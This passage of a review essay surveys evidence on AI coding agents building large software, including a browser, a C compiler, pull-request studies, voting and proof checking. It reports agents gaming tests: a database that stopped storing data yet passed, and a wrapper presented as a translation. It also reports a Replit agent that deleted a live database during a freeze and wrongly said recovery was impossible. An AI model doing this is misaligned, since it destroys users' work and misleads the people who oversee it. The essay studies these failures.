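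A program that compiles can still be very hard to change. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the browser 1.3 stars out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems the company sees. The company estimates that changing FastRender would take about four times as long as making a similar change to a four-star program. The architecture scored 2.1 out of 5 because its components were tightly connected, so a change to one was more likely to disrupt another. Software Improvement Group sells the tool that produced these scores, which examines code without running it. The scores are still worrying for the project's future, because the chance of success falls faster as a program grows when more of its parts can affect each other.

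Lin concedes part of this. The early version without JavaScript had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin attributes to a poor initial specification. In a later run, agents reorganised the program into many self-contained packages. This left it badly broken, but within a few days they had it working again. If that account is right, agents can sometimes repair the structure of a very large program as well as its individual faults.

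### One person and one agent

embedding-shape, the critic who had tried to compile FastRender, then built a browser with a single Codex agent using GPT-5.2, and kept a file of the project's requirements for it to consult. embedding-shape's forum thread *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* lists the rules, which included a three-day limit and a ban on outside Rust packages. The browser could use the operating system's own libraries, and relied on them to draw text and images.

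The result was about 20,000 lines long, roughly one-eightieth of the line count Willison gave for FastRender. Willison tried it on the same personal website and found everything in the right place except for one missing picture. Seeing this browser changed Willison's view that building one would require a complicated system of many agents and millions of lines of code.

GPT-5.2 wrote both browsers, so a better model is not the reason one of them rendered a comparable page with so much less code. The largest difference was probably the person directing the smaller project, who could look at the screen, decide what mattered next and keep the agent from working on anything else. Lin found that FastRender's agents, when told only to implement the standards, worked in depth on features that web pages rarely use. But FastRender also attempted much more, including a JavaScript engine, and some of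 its extra code was for features that a simple page does not need, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of that code was wasted.

### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Anthropic published its compiler experiment on 5 February 2026. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler, also in Rust. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access.

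The harness was simple. Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment with a copy of the code. When an agent finished a task, the harness started a new session with an empty context window, and the agent picked another task. Because each new session had no memory of earlier ones, Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes in the project. No agent was in charge. An agent claimed a task by creating a small text file named after it, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the second to choose again.

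Locks had failed at Cursor with about the same number of agents. One likely reason is that all of Cursor's agents had to lock the same file, while Carlini's had a separate lock for each task and rarely had to wait. The models also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the locks.

Carlini put most of the effort into tests, reasoning that the agents would solve the wrong problem if the tests were wrong. The test program printed only a few lines and put the details in a file, because long output would fill the context window. Agents also could not track time and could spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a quick option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample on every run, so it could detect when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered the whole suite.

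While many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent tried to compile a different real program, such as SQLite. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, was much harder to divide among the agents because compiling it is one enormous job. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, so they were no more useful than a single agent.

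Carlini solved this with GCC, a widely used compiler developed over decades. The harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in that selection. If it failed, the agent could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again to narrow down where the bug was. Halving the remaining files each time would find one faulty file among 1,000 in about ten attempts. Each agent had a different selection, so the agents could fix different bugs at the same time.

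Even when every file worked on its own, some pairs of files failed only when Claude's compiler had translated both, and the agents needed a further search to find them. These failures are examples of the faults between parts that the formula *n*(*n* − 1)/2 counts.

The finished compiler can build a version of Linux that boots on three kinds of processor. It can also compile FFmpeg, several databases and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini had tried the same project with earlier models. Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program, and the Opus 4 models before it could barely produce a working compiler. The improvement may not be due entirely to the model, because Carlini was also developing the harness.

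The token count is strong evidence that a long piece of work can survive wrong tokens. The agents generated 140 million tokens, or 1,400 for every line in the finished compiler. A line of code is usually about ten tokens, so around 99% of the output was reasoning, commands, tests and code that the agents later replaced. If no mistake could be repaired, the agents would have needed an error rate of about one in 200 million tokens to have an even chance of success. No model is close to that accurate, and the compiler succeeded because the agents kept finding and fixing their mistakes.

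### Where the compiler stopped improving

Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produces slower programs than GCC does with all optimisations off. It also fails to build some projects. The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, still had bugs when Carlini wrote the report, so the demonstration used GCC's instead.

Claude's compiler also relies on GCC for a small part of Linux that runs when certain processors start up. That part has to fit into 32 kilobytes, but the version Claude's compiler produced took up more than 60. Carlini tried hard to fix this and other problems, with limited success.

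Near the end of the project, the agents began to break existing features almost every time they added a new one. Carlini added an automatic check to stop changes from breaking working code, but new features and repairs still often broke something. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

Progress can stall in this way when repairs introduce new faults. If a program has *N* faults and each repair introduces *r* new ones on average, fixing all of them takes *N* + *rN* + *r*²*N* + … repairs, which adds up to *N*/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. A program that starts with 100 faults needs about 111 repairs if *r* is 0.1 and 1,000 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the agents never finish.

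Each repair to a larger program can break more existing features, so *r* probably rises as a program grows. Carlini's automatic check lowers *r* by rejecting changes that break a test, but it doesn't prevent damage that no test detects. A model that understands the program better should also have a lower *r*, and could build a larger program before it stalls. The point where Opus 4.6 stalled is therefore a limit for that model and harness, and need not apply to later ones.

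### What reviewers found in the compiler

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls it a competent textbook implementation, of the sort a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. The agents had divided the compiler into the usual stages and documented each one well. He saw nothing new in the design, which closely resembled LLVM's.

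The agents wrote the compiler without internet access, but Lattner believes that Claude had learned from the code of LLVM and GCC in training and in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. He doesn't object, since he learned from GCC himself while building another compiler. If he is right about Claude, though, the project is weaker evidence of how well agents can write programs that have no well-known precedent.

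Lattner's main criticism is that several design choices seem aimed at passing the tests instead of handling C programs in general. Lattner expects the compiler to do poorly on code outside its test suite, and cites bugs that users have reported as evidence.

The agents used SQLite, Redis and Linux as tests, and repaired the compiler until it could build them. Success with those programs shows that the agents could meet a demanding target, but a fair estimate of the compiler's reliability would need programs that they had never worked on. Carlini reports that the compiler builds many projects but not all, and doesn't give a rate.

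One of the first complaints on the project's GitHub page was that the compiler could not compile "hello world", a beginner's program that prints one line of text. It failed on that user's machine because it could not find some header files, not because it mistranslated the code. C programs depend on header files, which describe standard functions, and a few of these normally come with the compiler rather than the operating system. Claude's compiler had none of its own and looked for GCC's copies, which different Linux systems keep in different places.

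The compiler could still compile Linux because the kernel supplies its own headers. The other programs need the standard ones, but the agents had presumably compiled them in containers where the files were in the expected place. The fault is easy to fix and has little to do with how well the compiler translates C, but it is a good example of a mistake that thousands of tests can miss because they all run in the same environment.

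### A browser from a stronger model

The software developer Senko Rašić began a similar browser experiment, called SWB, in October 2026 with much newer models. *AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) describes its first seven weeks. Claude Opus 5.5 does the hardest work and smaller Claude models do the rest. Rašić names websites that should work, such as the BBC, Wikipedia and GitHub, and leaves every technical decision to the agents. Rašić also set clear rules about outside code. The agents may use general libraries, for instance to decode images, but must write everything specific to browsers themselves, including the JavaScript engine.

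They use Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on, much as Carlini's agents used GCC. An agent writes a small test page, sees how Chromium displays it, and makes SWB display it the same way. On the BBC page, all 2,745 elements are within two pixels of their positions in Chromium.

For the first few days, several agents worked in parallel, editing the same files and spending much of their time resolving conflicts. Rašić thought the project might collapse, and then had them finish, review and test one feature before starting the next. The work has gone smoothly since. Cursor had got hundreds of agents to work in parallel by dividing the tasks carefully, but a project with no deadline may be better off without parallel work.

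| | FastRender | One-person browser | C compiler | SWB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Agents at work | Up to about 2,000 | 1 | 16 | One feature at a time |
| Duration | About a week | Three days | Two weeks | Seven weeks so far |
| Lines of code | 1 to 3 million | 20,000 | 100,000 | 400,000, plus 500,000 of tests |
| Human role during the work | None during a run | Directed the agent | Improved the tests and harness | Chose the websites and the way of working |

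Rašić now uses SWB for everyday reading. Its JavaScript engine works on many sites but not on complex web applications, because the agents have yet to write many of the browser functions those applications need. Rašić paid only for an existing subscription, and estimates that the same work would have cost $7,000 to $10,000 at Anthropic's usage prices. Software Improvement Group mentions an estimate of several million dollars for FastRender.

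SWB has reached 400,000 lines, and Rašić has not yet noticed any difficulty in extending it. McKinney's agents had begun to struggle at about 100,000 lines, and Carlini's compiler stalled at about the same size, so SWB is a tentative sign that this size is not a fixed barrier. Rašić does not know Rust and has never looked at the code, so he would not notice a decline in its quality until new features started to fail. The agents also tuned the browser to the websites he visits most, so it may do worse on others.

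SWB is the work of one person with a cheap subscription, but AI companies have attempted other large systems with greater resources. TechRadar's *It feels like working with another staff-level engineer* reports that Anthropic's latest release, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, has already produced an operating system from scratch. This could be almost anything from a student exercise that starts up and prints some text to a rival to Linux. As with FastRender, it would be useful to know whether other people can build it, what it runs, and how much of it came from existing code.

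### How much a single case can prove

One working compiler shows that agents can write a compiler, but it is almost no help in estimating how often they would succeed. If an agent had a 5% chance of producing a compiler as good as Claude's, and 20 teams each made one attempt, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. A successful team would also be the most likely to publish. Carlini's report is better than most in this respect because it also describes the earlier models that failed.

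Nobody has reported repeating any of these projects from the start with the same model and harness. Building ten compilers the same way would show how much the results depend on luck and whether the agents always stall at a similar size. Researchers could also change one condition at a time, such as by removing GCC or the person who improved the tests. Without such trials, nobody can tell how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the engineer who set up the work.

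The cases also don't show whether success falls faster for agents than for people as tasks grow more complex. Ladybird's developers have spent years on their browser, but they want the public to be able to rely on it, and no human team has tried to write a rough browser in a week from the same instructions. Cursor, Anthropic and Rašić also each decided when their own program was good enough to show. Outsiders found faults within days, such as FastRender's 34 errors and the missing header files, which is a reason to wait for independent use before judging how reliable such a program is.

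## Observation of AI-written code in use

Benchmarks give an agent a fixed task and usually rule out human help. In ordinary projects, people choose an agent's tasks, correct its work and decide whether to keep it. Records of that work cover far more code than any benchmark, but the results depend on people's choices and corrections as well as the agents' ability.

Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. To change a project, a programmer or an agent usually opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the project's code. Many studies use AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025, so the models behind them are at least 16 months old.

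AIDev attributes each pull request to a person or an agent based on traces such as the account that opened it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) checked 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, a person had shared the work in 22%, and a person had done all of it in 6%. The rest were unclear. The human comparison groups are also uncertain, because people do not always disclose that they used an agent. *Agent or Human?* (2026) found that Claude Code's descriptions of its changes were typically about seven times as long as people's in the same project, but the changes themselves differed much less. An agent that leaves no signature can therefore be hard to recognise from its code.

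### Which changes projects accept

Projects accept agents' pull requests somewhat less often than people's. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reported acceptance rates of 83.8% for Claude Code and 91.0% for people. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found rates of 76.8% for 31,268 pull requests from agents in the AIDev dataset and 82.8% for 6,135 from people.

Comparisons that pool different projects can mislead. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined code that sets up servers and networks. Overall, projects merged 87.4% of the pull requests from undisclosed agents and 78.9% of those from people. But when the study compared pull requests within the same project and adjusted for size and date, the undisclosed agents' merge rate was 4 percentage points lower than people's. These agents had evidently done more of their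 work in projects that merge almost everything. In the same comparison, the merge rate for agents that disclosed themselves was 10.4 points lower than people's.

Part of the gap in merge rates reflects who has permission to merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers pull requests meant to make programs faster. Someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's, and projects merged nearly all of these. Among those that nobody else had approved, projects merged 12% of agents' pull requests and 61% of people's, mostly because the person who wrote the code also merged it.

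Projects also sometimes reject agents' pull requests for reasons other than bad code. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) classified 562 rejected pull requests from agents. Projects had closed 228 of them without meaningful human attention, and 142 duplicated other work. Only 133 were rejected because of the code itself, usually because it failed the project's automatic checks.

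Acceptance is also weak evidence of quality. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that 57.7% of the agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes. That leaves little time to review anything complicated, although the developer who started the agent may have read the code beforehand. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 58% of the agents' reviewed pull requests were reviewed only by other agents, and 8% only by people.

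### Fixes, reversals and later changes

Faults that surface after a merge are more informative. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for pull requests that changed at least one of the same files within 30 days of an earlier merge. A language model then judged whether each one fixed something the earlier change had introduced, and a person who checked a sample agreed with 90% of the fixes it identified. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's. The 95% confidence interval is 1.10 to 2.39, so the true difference could be slight or more than twofold.

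*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from AI agents with 2,275 from people, all in popular Python projects. The agents introduced bugs about as often as people or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) counted how often programmers reverted a commit, which usually means it caused trouble. They identified agents by their accounts, author names and signatures. Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 added lines until someone changed or deleted them, or until the end of 2025. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) counted later commits to 508 agent-created files and 508 human-created files in 100 projects.

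| Measure | Source | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests that needed a fix within 30 days | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Commits later reversed: Claude Code | Khosravani and Mockus | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Commits later reversed: Aider | Khosravani and Mockus | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Commits later reversed: OpenHands | Khosravani and Mockus | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Added lines later changed: Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code | Rahman and colleagues | 24.1% | 34.5% |
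| Added lines later changed: Devin | Rahman and colleagues | 38.0% | 34.5% |
| Later commits per file | *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The differences are small and go in both directions, and some depend on the counting method. When Rahman and colleagues give every pull request equal weight, agents' lines generally last longer than people's. When every line counts equally, a few enormous pull requests dominate and the difference is no longer statistically significant. Lines can also survive because nobody uses them or because programmers are afraid to change them. About a third of the changes programmers did make were bug fixes, for both agents' and people's lines.

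Khosravani and Mockus also checked which commit had last changed a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Agents had made that commit much less often than their share of all commits would predict, and Claude Code had made it only a third as often as predicted. They take this as evidence that AI-written commits don't introduce more faults. However, the measure excludes bugs that agents fix themselves, and in the data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the agent that wrote the faulty change also opened 69.6% of the fixes. Agents may also work in parts of a project that people rarely revisit.

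Automatic code analysis gives higher fault rates, but it also counts minor problems. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) analysed 302,600 commits signed by AI assistants in 6,299 projects. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of the commits introduced at least one problem with correctness, security or style, and 22.7% of the problems remained in the latest version. Without the same figures for human commits, these rates do not show whether AI made the code worse.

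### How selection affects the results

People tend to give agents tasks they expect the agents to finish. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents mostly did repetitive, well-structured work. The projects that Ehsani and colleagues studied merged 84% of agents' changes to documentation but only 55% of their changes to performance. An agent can therefore have a good overall record because it gets easy work.

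People also repair agents' code before it ships. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that only 54.1% of the merged pull requests from four agents consisted entirely of commits signed by the agents. Fault rates after a merge therefore often reflect the combined work of an agent and a person. These rates are useful to a company deciding whether to adopt agents, but they do not measure the agent's own error rate.

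Failures often leave no public record, because a developer who dislikes an agent's work can delete it without opening a pull request. This hides more failures on hard tasks than on easy ones, since agents fail more often on hard tasks. Suppose that an agent succeeds on 95% of small changes and 50% of large ones, and that developers discard four-fifths of the failures before anyone else sees them. Of every 100 large changes, 50 successes and 10 failures become public, which gives an apparent success rate of 83%. The apparent rate for small changes is 99%, so a fall of 45 percentage points would look like a fall of 16.

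Results also depend on how AI-written code is detected. Codex opened 87% of the agents' pull requests in AIDev, so pooled results mostly describe Codex. Claude Code opened only 5,137, but Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 of its commits by searching for signatures. The recorded work of a single agent can also differ between pull requests and direct commits. New features made up 45% of Devin's classified pull requests but only 21% of its classified direct commits, which were more often bug fixes.

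### Larger changes and larger projects

Agents' unmerged pull requests tend to be slightly larger than their merged ones. If we pick one of each at random from the data of Ehsani and colleagues, the unmerged one changes more lines about 58% of the time. Size may matter partly because large changes are tedious to review. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that projects merged agents' security-related changes 15.8 percentage points less often than agents' other changes, largely because the security changes were bigger. For changes written by people, the gap was 4.3 points.

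*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* found that each extra commit in a pull request lowered the odds of a merge by about 5%, while the numbers of files and directories made no significant difference. But reviewers who are unhappy with a change often ask for more commits, so a high commit count can reflect problems with the change as well as a demanding task.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues provide the best evidence that complexity leads to faults. They compared agents' merged pull requests within the same project, holding the number of files constant. If one had ten times as many commits as another, its odds of needing a later fix were 6.1 times as high. That would raise the average 4.5% chance to about 22%. The number of commits probably reflects difficulty better than line counts do, because it rises when an agent has to keep trying. But the relationship disappeared when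 they pooled all the projects, and they did not measure it for pull requests written by people.

Evidence on the effect of project size is more indirect. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) studied 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and counted those that pointed to existing code outside the change, such as a function the agent could have reused. The odds of such a comment were 1.35 times as high in a project with ten times as many code files. The odds rose slightly less steeply for people's pull requests, but this difference disappeared when Farrag adjusted for the agent and the month. After a correction for counting errors, the estimates were also too imprecise to confirm any rise with project size.

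The age of the code has had even less study. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' merge rates stayed fairly stable over time within each project, but they measured time from the project's first agent pull request, so a 20-year-old program and a new one could both be in their first quarter. Russo accounted for the age and size of each project and for features of the pull requests, and still found that differences between projects made up about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests waited for a decision. Waiting time doesn't measure faults, but local habits clearly have a large effect on these records.

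This evidence suggests that agents' changes go wrong more often when they are larger and take more work. It is too weak to show how quickly errors rise with complexity, or whether they rise faster for agents than for people. Selection effects probably make the rise look less steep than it is.

### Outages and lost data

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, cites a report that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI-written code. This could happen even if the code is quite reliable. An organisation that releases 1,000 AI-written changes, each with a 0.16% chance of causing an outage, has an 80% chance of at least one outage. Comparing AI-written code with human-written code would require the number of AI-written changes released and the outage rate for human-written changes.

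It is hard to tell whether AI-written code caused a particular outage. On 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded all departures in the United States for more than four hours, and Microsoft's Outlook and Teams failed on the same day. Many people suspected AI. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) relays Microsoft's explanation that AI agents had nothing to do with its outage. In July the company had released a fix for the servers in front of its Microsoft 365 services. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load, and the bug went unnoticed for over three months.

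According to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, AI did contribute to some of that month's outages in another way. Companies were rushing to fix security flaws that AI had found, and some of the fixes caused failures. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, also links the outages to the faster discovery of bugs. Neither explanation requires AI to have written the faulty fixes.

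An agent can also do damage without writing any faulty code. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and promised to keep development and live databases apart. Lemkin restored the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible. Better testing of the agent's code would not have prevented the deletion, because the harness let one bad command reach the live data.

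### Migrations and very fast builds

Companies have reported their clearest large successes in migrations, which make the same kind of change throughout a codebase. Airbnb's engineers wrote in 2025 that they had used language models to move almost 3,500 test files from one testing library to another in six weeks, a job estimated to take a year and a half by hand. Google's engineers described 39 migrations in which three developers submitted 93,574 edits over a year, 69% of them generated by a model. Both accounts come only from the companies.

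These jobs involve a very large number of lines, but they are much less complex because the parts interact so little. Each of Airbnb's files was largely a separate task, like the 200 file converters described earlier, and the engineers could retry a failed file without affecting the others. Automatic checks identified the failures, and people finished the files that the models could not. Migrations are good evidence that agents can do a lot of repetitive work reliably with this kind of support, but not that they can manage a design with many interacting parts.

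*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) describes the Craft suite, a set of 12 open-source applications modelled on commercial programs such as Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD. In 12 days of public development, the suite grew to 2.6 million lines of code and 30,928 test functions. At least 61% of its 11,760 commits credit an AI tool, most often Claude Opus 5.5, and others may have involved one without crediting it.

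The developers' plans class nine of the suite's applications as alpha versions, an early stage of testing, and the other three as pre-alpha. The developers estimate that the median application is 50% ready for real work. More than 2,000 people outside the project have reported problems or requested changes, which means many people are at least trying the software. Malo and colleagues chose the suite because its development was unusually fast and visible, and they do not treat it as typical.

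Twelve days is also too short to learn how hard the code will be to maintain. Malo and colleagues' formula for the cost of building software includes the costs of writing, checking, maintenance and failure. Better agents clearly reduce the first, but the paper leaves open whether they reduce the other three. To find out, Malo and colleagues propose setting a standard for the finished software before an agent starts, then recording the human time, repairs and running costs for as long as a customer would otherwise have paid for a commercial product.

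## Trials of checking, voting and proof

A model that hasn't improved can still complete longer tasks if something else catches more of its mistakes. Engineers can add automatic checks, take a vote among several answers, use more agents or longer runs, or require a proof that a computer can check.

### Compilers and tests

A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, such as a call to a function that does not exist. Tests catch some of the mistakes the compiler accepts, and comparing the program with a reference program may catch some that the tests miss. The table shows how much these checks could increase the length of the tasks an agent can complete if it makes a mistake at 1% of steps.

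| Checks | Steps with a mistake left in | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 69 steps |
| A compiler that catches half of the mistakes | 0.5% | 138 steps |
| The compiler, and tests that catch 80% of the rest | 0.1% | 693 steps |
| Both, and a comparison that catches 80% of what remains | 0.02% | 3,465 steps |

The last check multiplies the length of task the agent can complete by five only because it catches mistakes that the tests miss. If the agent compares the two programs on the same inputs it used in its tests, the comparison might catch only a tenth of the remaining mistakes, and the length would rise from 693 steps to 770.

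Agents' own checks often miss faults. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, examined 17 runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol worked on hard programs from ProgramBench. In every run, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed, although many hidden tests still failed. One agent rebuilding a database tool never connected to a database in its tests. Another was rebuilding a compiler and made it wrongly reject any string followed by a line break, which occurs in every import line. The agent then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, so none could reveal the fault.

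Lyu and colleagues told a single agent to try all the reference program's commands and options before writing any code, and to check each recorded result before finishing. On the hard programs, this instruction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average test pass rate by almost 7 percentage points, from 56%, at about one and a half times the cost. The median gain was only 1.3 points, so a few programs account for most of the improvement. On one of them, a tool for managing database structures, the pass rate rose from 47% to 75%. The instruction made little difference to two newer models. It also requires a reference program, which most projects lack. When the agent had only a written specification and was told to check every example in it, its score fell on all four tasks.

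### When an agent games the tests

An agent can also pass tests without doing the job. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed its tests. In the translation benchmark described earlier, Codex passed nearly every test by wrapping the original program instead of translating it.

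Weak tests let through more wrong code when an agent can retry, particularly on hard tasks. Suppose that 10% of an agent's attempts are correct, 2% are wrong but pass the tests, and the rest fail. If the agent keeps trying until an attempt passes, the result will be correct 83% of the time. On a harder task, perhaps only 1% of attempts are correct, while 2% are still wrong but pass. The agent will still pass eventually, but the result will be correct only a third of the time. More attempts don't change that share, but better tests can raise it.

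### Voting on a million steps

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate request to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each request contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model replied with the next move and the new position. Because the requests left out the rest of the history, earlier reasoning could not confuse the model.

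The system asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes go to the same answer, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*), where *k* is the required lead. When *p* is 99%, a single vote is wrong 1 time in 100, but an answer accepted with a lead of three is wrong about 1 time in 970,000.

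| Required lead, when each vote is right 99% of the time | Length completed half the time | Success on 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| No voting | 69 moves | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 6,800 moves | Practically zero |
| 3 votes | About 670,000 moves | 34% |
| 4 votes | About 67 million moves | 99% |

With a fixed lead, the success rate still falls exponentially as tasks get longer. However, requiring a lead of one more vote makes tasks about 99 times as long feasible and adds only about one request per move.

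GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was nearer to 0.1%. At that rate, the formula predicts a 99.9% chance of success with a lead of three. The system made every move correctly in the one full run that Meyerson and colleagues report. They also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time. This reduced the number of moves on which several votes were wrong at once, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

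### Why voting rarely suits a whole program

Voting removes only occasional mistakes. If the wrong answer is more likely than the right one, voting makes the result worse. For example, if a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, accepting the first answer to lead by three votes cuts the chance of being right from 40% to 23%.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested voting on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which a player swaps two blocks of coloured pieces. With 11 pieces on each side, which takes 143 moves, voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76%. With 13 on each side, which takes 195 moves, the model never succeeded, even with voting. It made almost no mistakes on most moves, but was wrong more than half the time on a few. When votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model work out several moves ahead, which could expose a contradiction. It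 then solved 76% of the larger puzzles. Different models mostly made mistakes on different moves, so a vote among several models might also help.

In software, most of the voters could misunderstand a requirement in the same way. Software is also harder to divide into steps. In the puzzle, a model can choose its next move from the position of the 20 disks alone, but a change to a program may depend on code anywhere in it. Somebody must also decide what the steps are, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy for the puzzle in advance.

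If the steps are too large, the votes stop agreeing, because two long attempts rarely match on every decision. Even two correct versions of a function seldom have the same text, so a voting system would have to compare what they do, which again requires good tests. Meyerson and colleagues have also had agents vote on how to divide a problem. They report promising early results, but only on multiplying large numbers.

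### Parallel agents

A programmer can also let one agent divide a job among several others. Lyu and colleagues tested this on 30 randomly chosen programs from ProgramBench and 30 from NL2Repo, where agents build Python libraries from written specifications. They compared an agent working alone with one that could run up to 20 subagents at once.

| Benchmark and model | Test pass rate, one agent | Test pass rate, with subagents | Cost compared with one agent |
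|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

The gains are small compared with chance variation, since two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from one program, on which the single agent passed 13% of the tests and the team passed 88%. For the same money, a single agent generally did at least as well as a team.

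Subagents helped more on the hard ProgramBench tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they raised the average score on 16 hard programs by 8.8 points, slightly more than the instruction to examine the reference program first did. The gain fell to 6.0 points with the next model and 2.8 with the one after that. Lyu and colleagues suggest that this is because newer models working alone check more of their own work. But on the ten hard programs in the random sample, the median gain rose with each newer model, from 2.0 to 8.4 points, so the trend is uncertain.

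Dividing the work can also leave gaps between the parts. In one trial, the main agent wrote the core of an interpreter for the language Lua and gave each of its nine standard libraries to a subagent. Some of the libraries needed access to a record of which functions were running, but no agent had provided it. This caused 69 of the 76 test failures that the single agent avoided.

### Longer runs

Many coding benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 of computing per task, according to Epoch AI, even when a person would need weeks for the work. To test the effect of more time, Lyu and colleagues chose three hard programs on which a single agent had passed only about half of the tests. Whenever an agent reported that it had finished, they told it how much time was left and asked it to continue. GPT-5.6 Sol's median score rose to about 75%, but each program cost up to about $270, compared with under $20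 for an ordinary run.

Better checking can sometimes help as much as extra time. Claude Opus 5.5 worked on the database tool for an hour and stopped at 82%. It reached 91% when made to continue for four hours, and 92% when told to examine the reference program first. Each figure comes from a single run.

Progress also slows in long runs. On a program that displays the differences between files, Opus 5.5's score did not change for almost five of its eight hours. GPT-6.1 Sol got stuck on the same program after spending an hour on the only open item in its notes. Lyu and colleagues then gave its code to a new session with an empty context window. Within half an hour, the code was passing 10 to 20 more tests. New sessions made faster early progress in all six of their comparisons, but in five the old session had nearly caught up by the end.

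### What a proof checker changes

A formal proof, unlike a test, can show that a program has some property for every input. Proof assistants such as Lean provide a language for writing proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel can accept an invalid step only if it has a bug.

Suppose that a proof needs 29,500 intermediate theorems. Without a checker, an author who gets each one right 99% of the time has less than one chance in 10¹²⁸ of getting them all right. With a checker that rejects every invalid step, even an author who fails at half of all attempts needs only about 59,000 attempts on average, and the finished proof contains no invalid steps. Mistakes delay the proof instead of making it wrong, and the time needed grows only in proportion to the proof's length. The author may still never finish if one of the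 theorems is too hard or false.

Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had this many intermediate theorems. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with only occasional advice from a researcher about what to prove next. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that the proof has no unproved placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

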